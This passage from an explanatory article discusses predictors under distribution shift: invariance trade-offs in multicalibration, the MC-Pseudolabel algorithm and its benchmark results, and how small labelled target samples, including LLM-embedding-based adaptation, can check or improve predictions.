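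Adding more weighting functions doesn't solve the problem, because eventually no useful predictor can pass. If only age is recorded, a predictor would have to give old people 50% to be calibrated for the source and 30% to be calibrated for the hospital with the better treatment. Giving everybody the same prediction fails too, because the two populations have different means, 18% and 22%. Wu and colleagues use the extreme case h(x, y) = y, which corresponds to a target made up only of people with the outcome. To pass that audit as well as ordinary calibration, a predictor would have to predict every person's outcome perfectly. Weights that depend only on covariates never cause this problem, because a predictor that gives the true outcome rates always passes.

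Invariance also reduces accuracy in hospitals where the unstable covariate helps prediction. Dropping the flag raises the average squared error among old patients in A and B from 0.16 to 0.25. If most future hospitals resemble those two, the predictor that fails in C would serve patients better. Wu and colleagues show that the choice of weighting functions controls this trade-off between accuracy and invariance. As a predictor relies on more covariates, the set of functions that protect invariance shrinks.

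### MC-Pseudolabel

Their training algorithm, MC-Pseudolabel, starts from any trained predictor and repeats four steps.

1. Round the predictions to a limited number of values and group the records by prediction.
2. Within each group, fit a linear regression that predicts the outcome from the weighting functions.
3. Use the fitted values as new labels, called *pseudolabels*.
4. Retrain the model to predict the pseudolabels from the covariates alone.

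It stops when the pseudolabels' advantage in squared error over the model's own predictions no longer shrinks. If the remaining advantage is small, the model is provably close to multicalibrated.

With several environments, the weighting functions come from a classifier that estimates which environment a record belongs to from its covariates and outcome. For example, among people with a certain prediction, a high outcome may be typical of one environment. The regression then moves the pseudolabels, which weakens their link to the unstable covariate, and the retrained model relies on that covariate less. With a single environment, Wu and colleagues instead use the squared error of a simple model as the weighting function, assuming that hidden minorities are the people it predicts badly.

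They prove that the algorithm reaches the invariant predictor when the covariates and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution, but it can get stuck when outcomes are yes or no. In the example with A and B, the old patients with a prediction of 80% are all flagged, so the environment classifier has just two outputs for them, one for those with the outcome and one for those without. A straight line fits two points perfectly, so the pseudolabels equal the original outcomes, and retraining produces the same predictor. The team would at least notice the problem, because the pseudolabels' advantage would stay large. Wu and colleagues present the algorithm as a method for numerical outcomes and leave classification to later work.

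They tested it on three such outcomes. The first was an index of poverty, estimated from satellite images of countries absent from training, with urban and rural areas as environments. The second was income, with occupations as environments. The third was a merchant ship's power consumption when the time period and wind conditions had changed, without environment labels. The last column shows how much of the gap between ordinary training and training on target data the method closed.

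| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | MC-Pseudolabel | Trained on target data | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9% |
| Income | Root-mean-square error | 0.487 | 0.428 | 0.332 | 38% |
| Ship power | Root-mean-square error | 1.92 | 1.61 | 1.18 | 42% |

MC-Pseudolabel had the best result on all three tasks among methods that chose their settings without target data. Only the income result is clearly more than chance. Its standard error is about 0.009, and the next best method reached 0.455. For poverty and ship power, the standard errors are 0.07 and 0.20, so the differences from other methods could easily be noise. When every method could use target data to choose its settings, a form of DRO did slightly better on ship power, with an error of 1.49 against 1.52. MC-Pseudolabel had another advantage on that task.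 Its models with low error on the source also tended to have low error on the target, which helps a team that has no target data and can only choose by source error.

None of these tests measured the error of a target average.

### What a small labelled sample can do

A hospital can check a published predictor directly by following some of its own patients until their outcomes are known, averaging Y − p(X) over them, and comparing the result with zero. At the hospital where the predictor is 12 points too high, this average has a standard error of about 4 points with 100 patients, and a test at the usual 5% level would detect the error about 83% of the time. With 32 patients, the test would detect it only 37% of the time. Detecting a 2-point error about 83% of the time would take about 3,900 patients.

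The hospital can also correct the estimate by adding the same average to the imputed mean. With 100 patients, the corrected estimate has no bias and a standard error of 4.1 points. But averaging those patients' outcomes without the predictor is just as precise. The predictor exaggerates the difference between young and old so much at this hospital that using it adds no precision. If its original error had been only 2 points, the correction would usually have made the estimate worse.

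New labels are more useful when they come from people whose outcomes have changed. If the hospital knew that only old patients differed from the source, following 100 of them would reduce the standard error to 2.7 points. Liu and colleagues tried a version of this in the Puerto Rico example. They fitted one model to each population and used a shallow decision tree to describe the people for whom the two models disagreed most. Adding 250 labelled records of such people to the training data improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random ones. However, finding those people required labelled data from Puerto Rico, so the hospital would need a small random sample before choosing whom to follow.

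For individual predictions, a few labels from the target population can recover some of the lost performance. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume that nobody can generalise to a completely unknown population, and look for models that are easy to adjust. They wrote each census record out as text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They then adjusted the network with 32 labelled records from the target state and used 32 more to choose its settings. When they predicted who had public health insurance, the adjustment raised performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points across 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs. The adjustment produces a separate model for each target state, not a single predictor for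 all of them.
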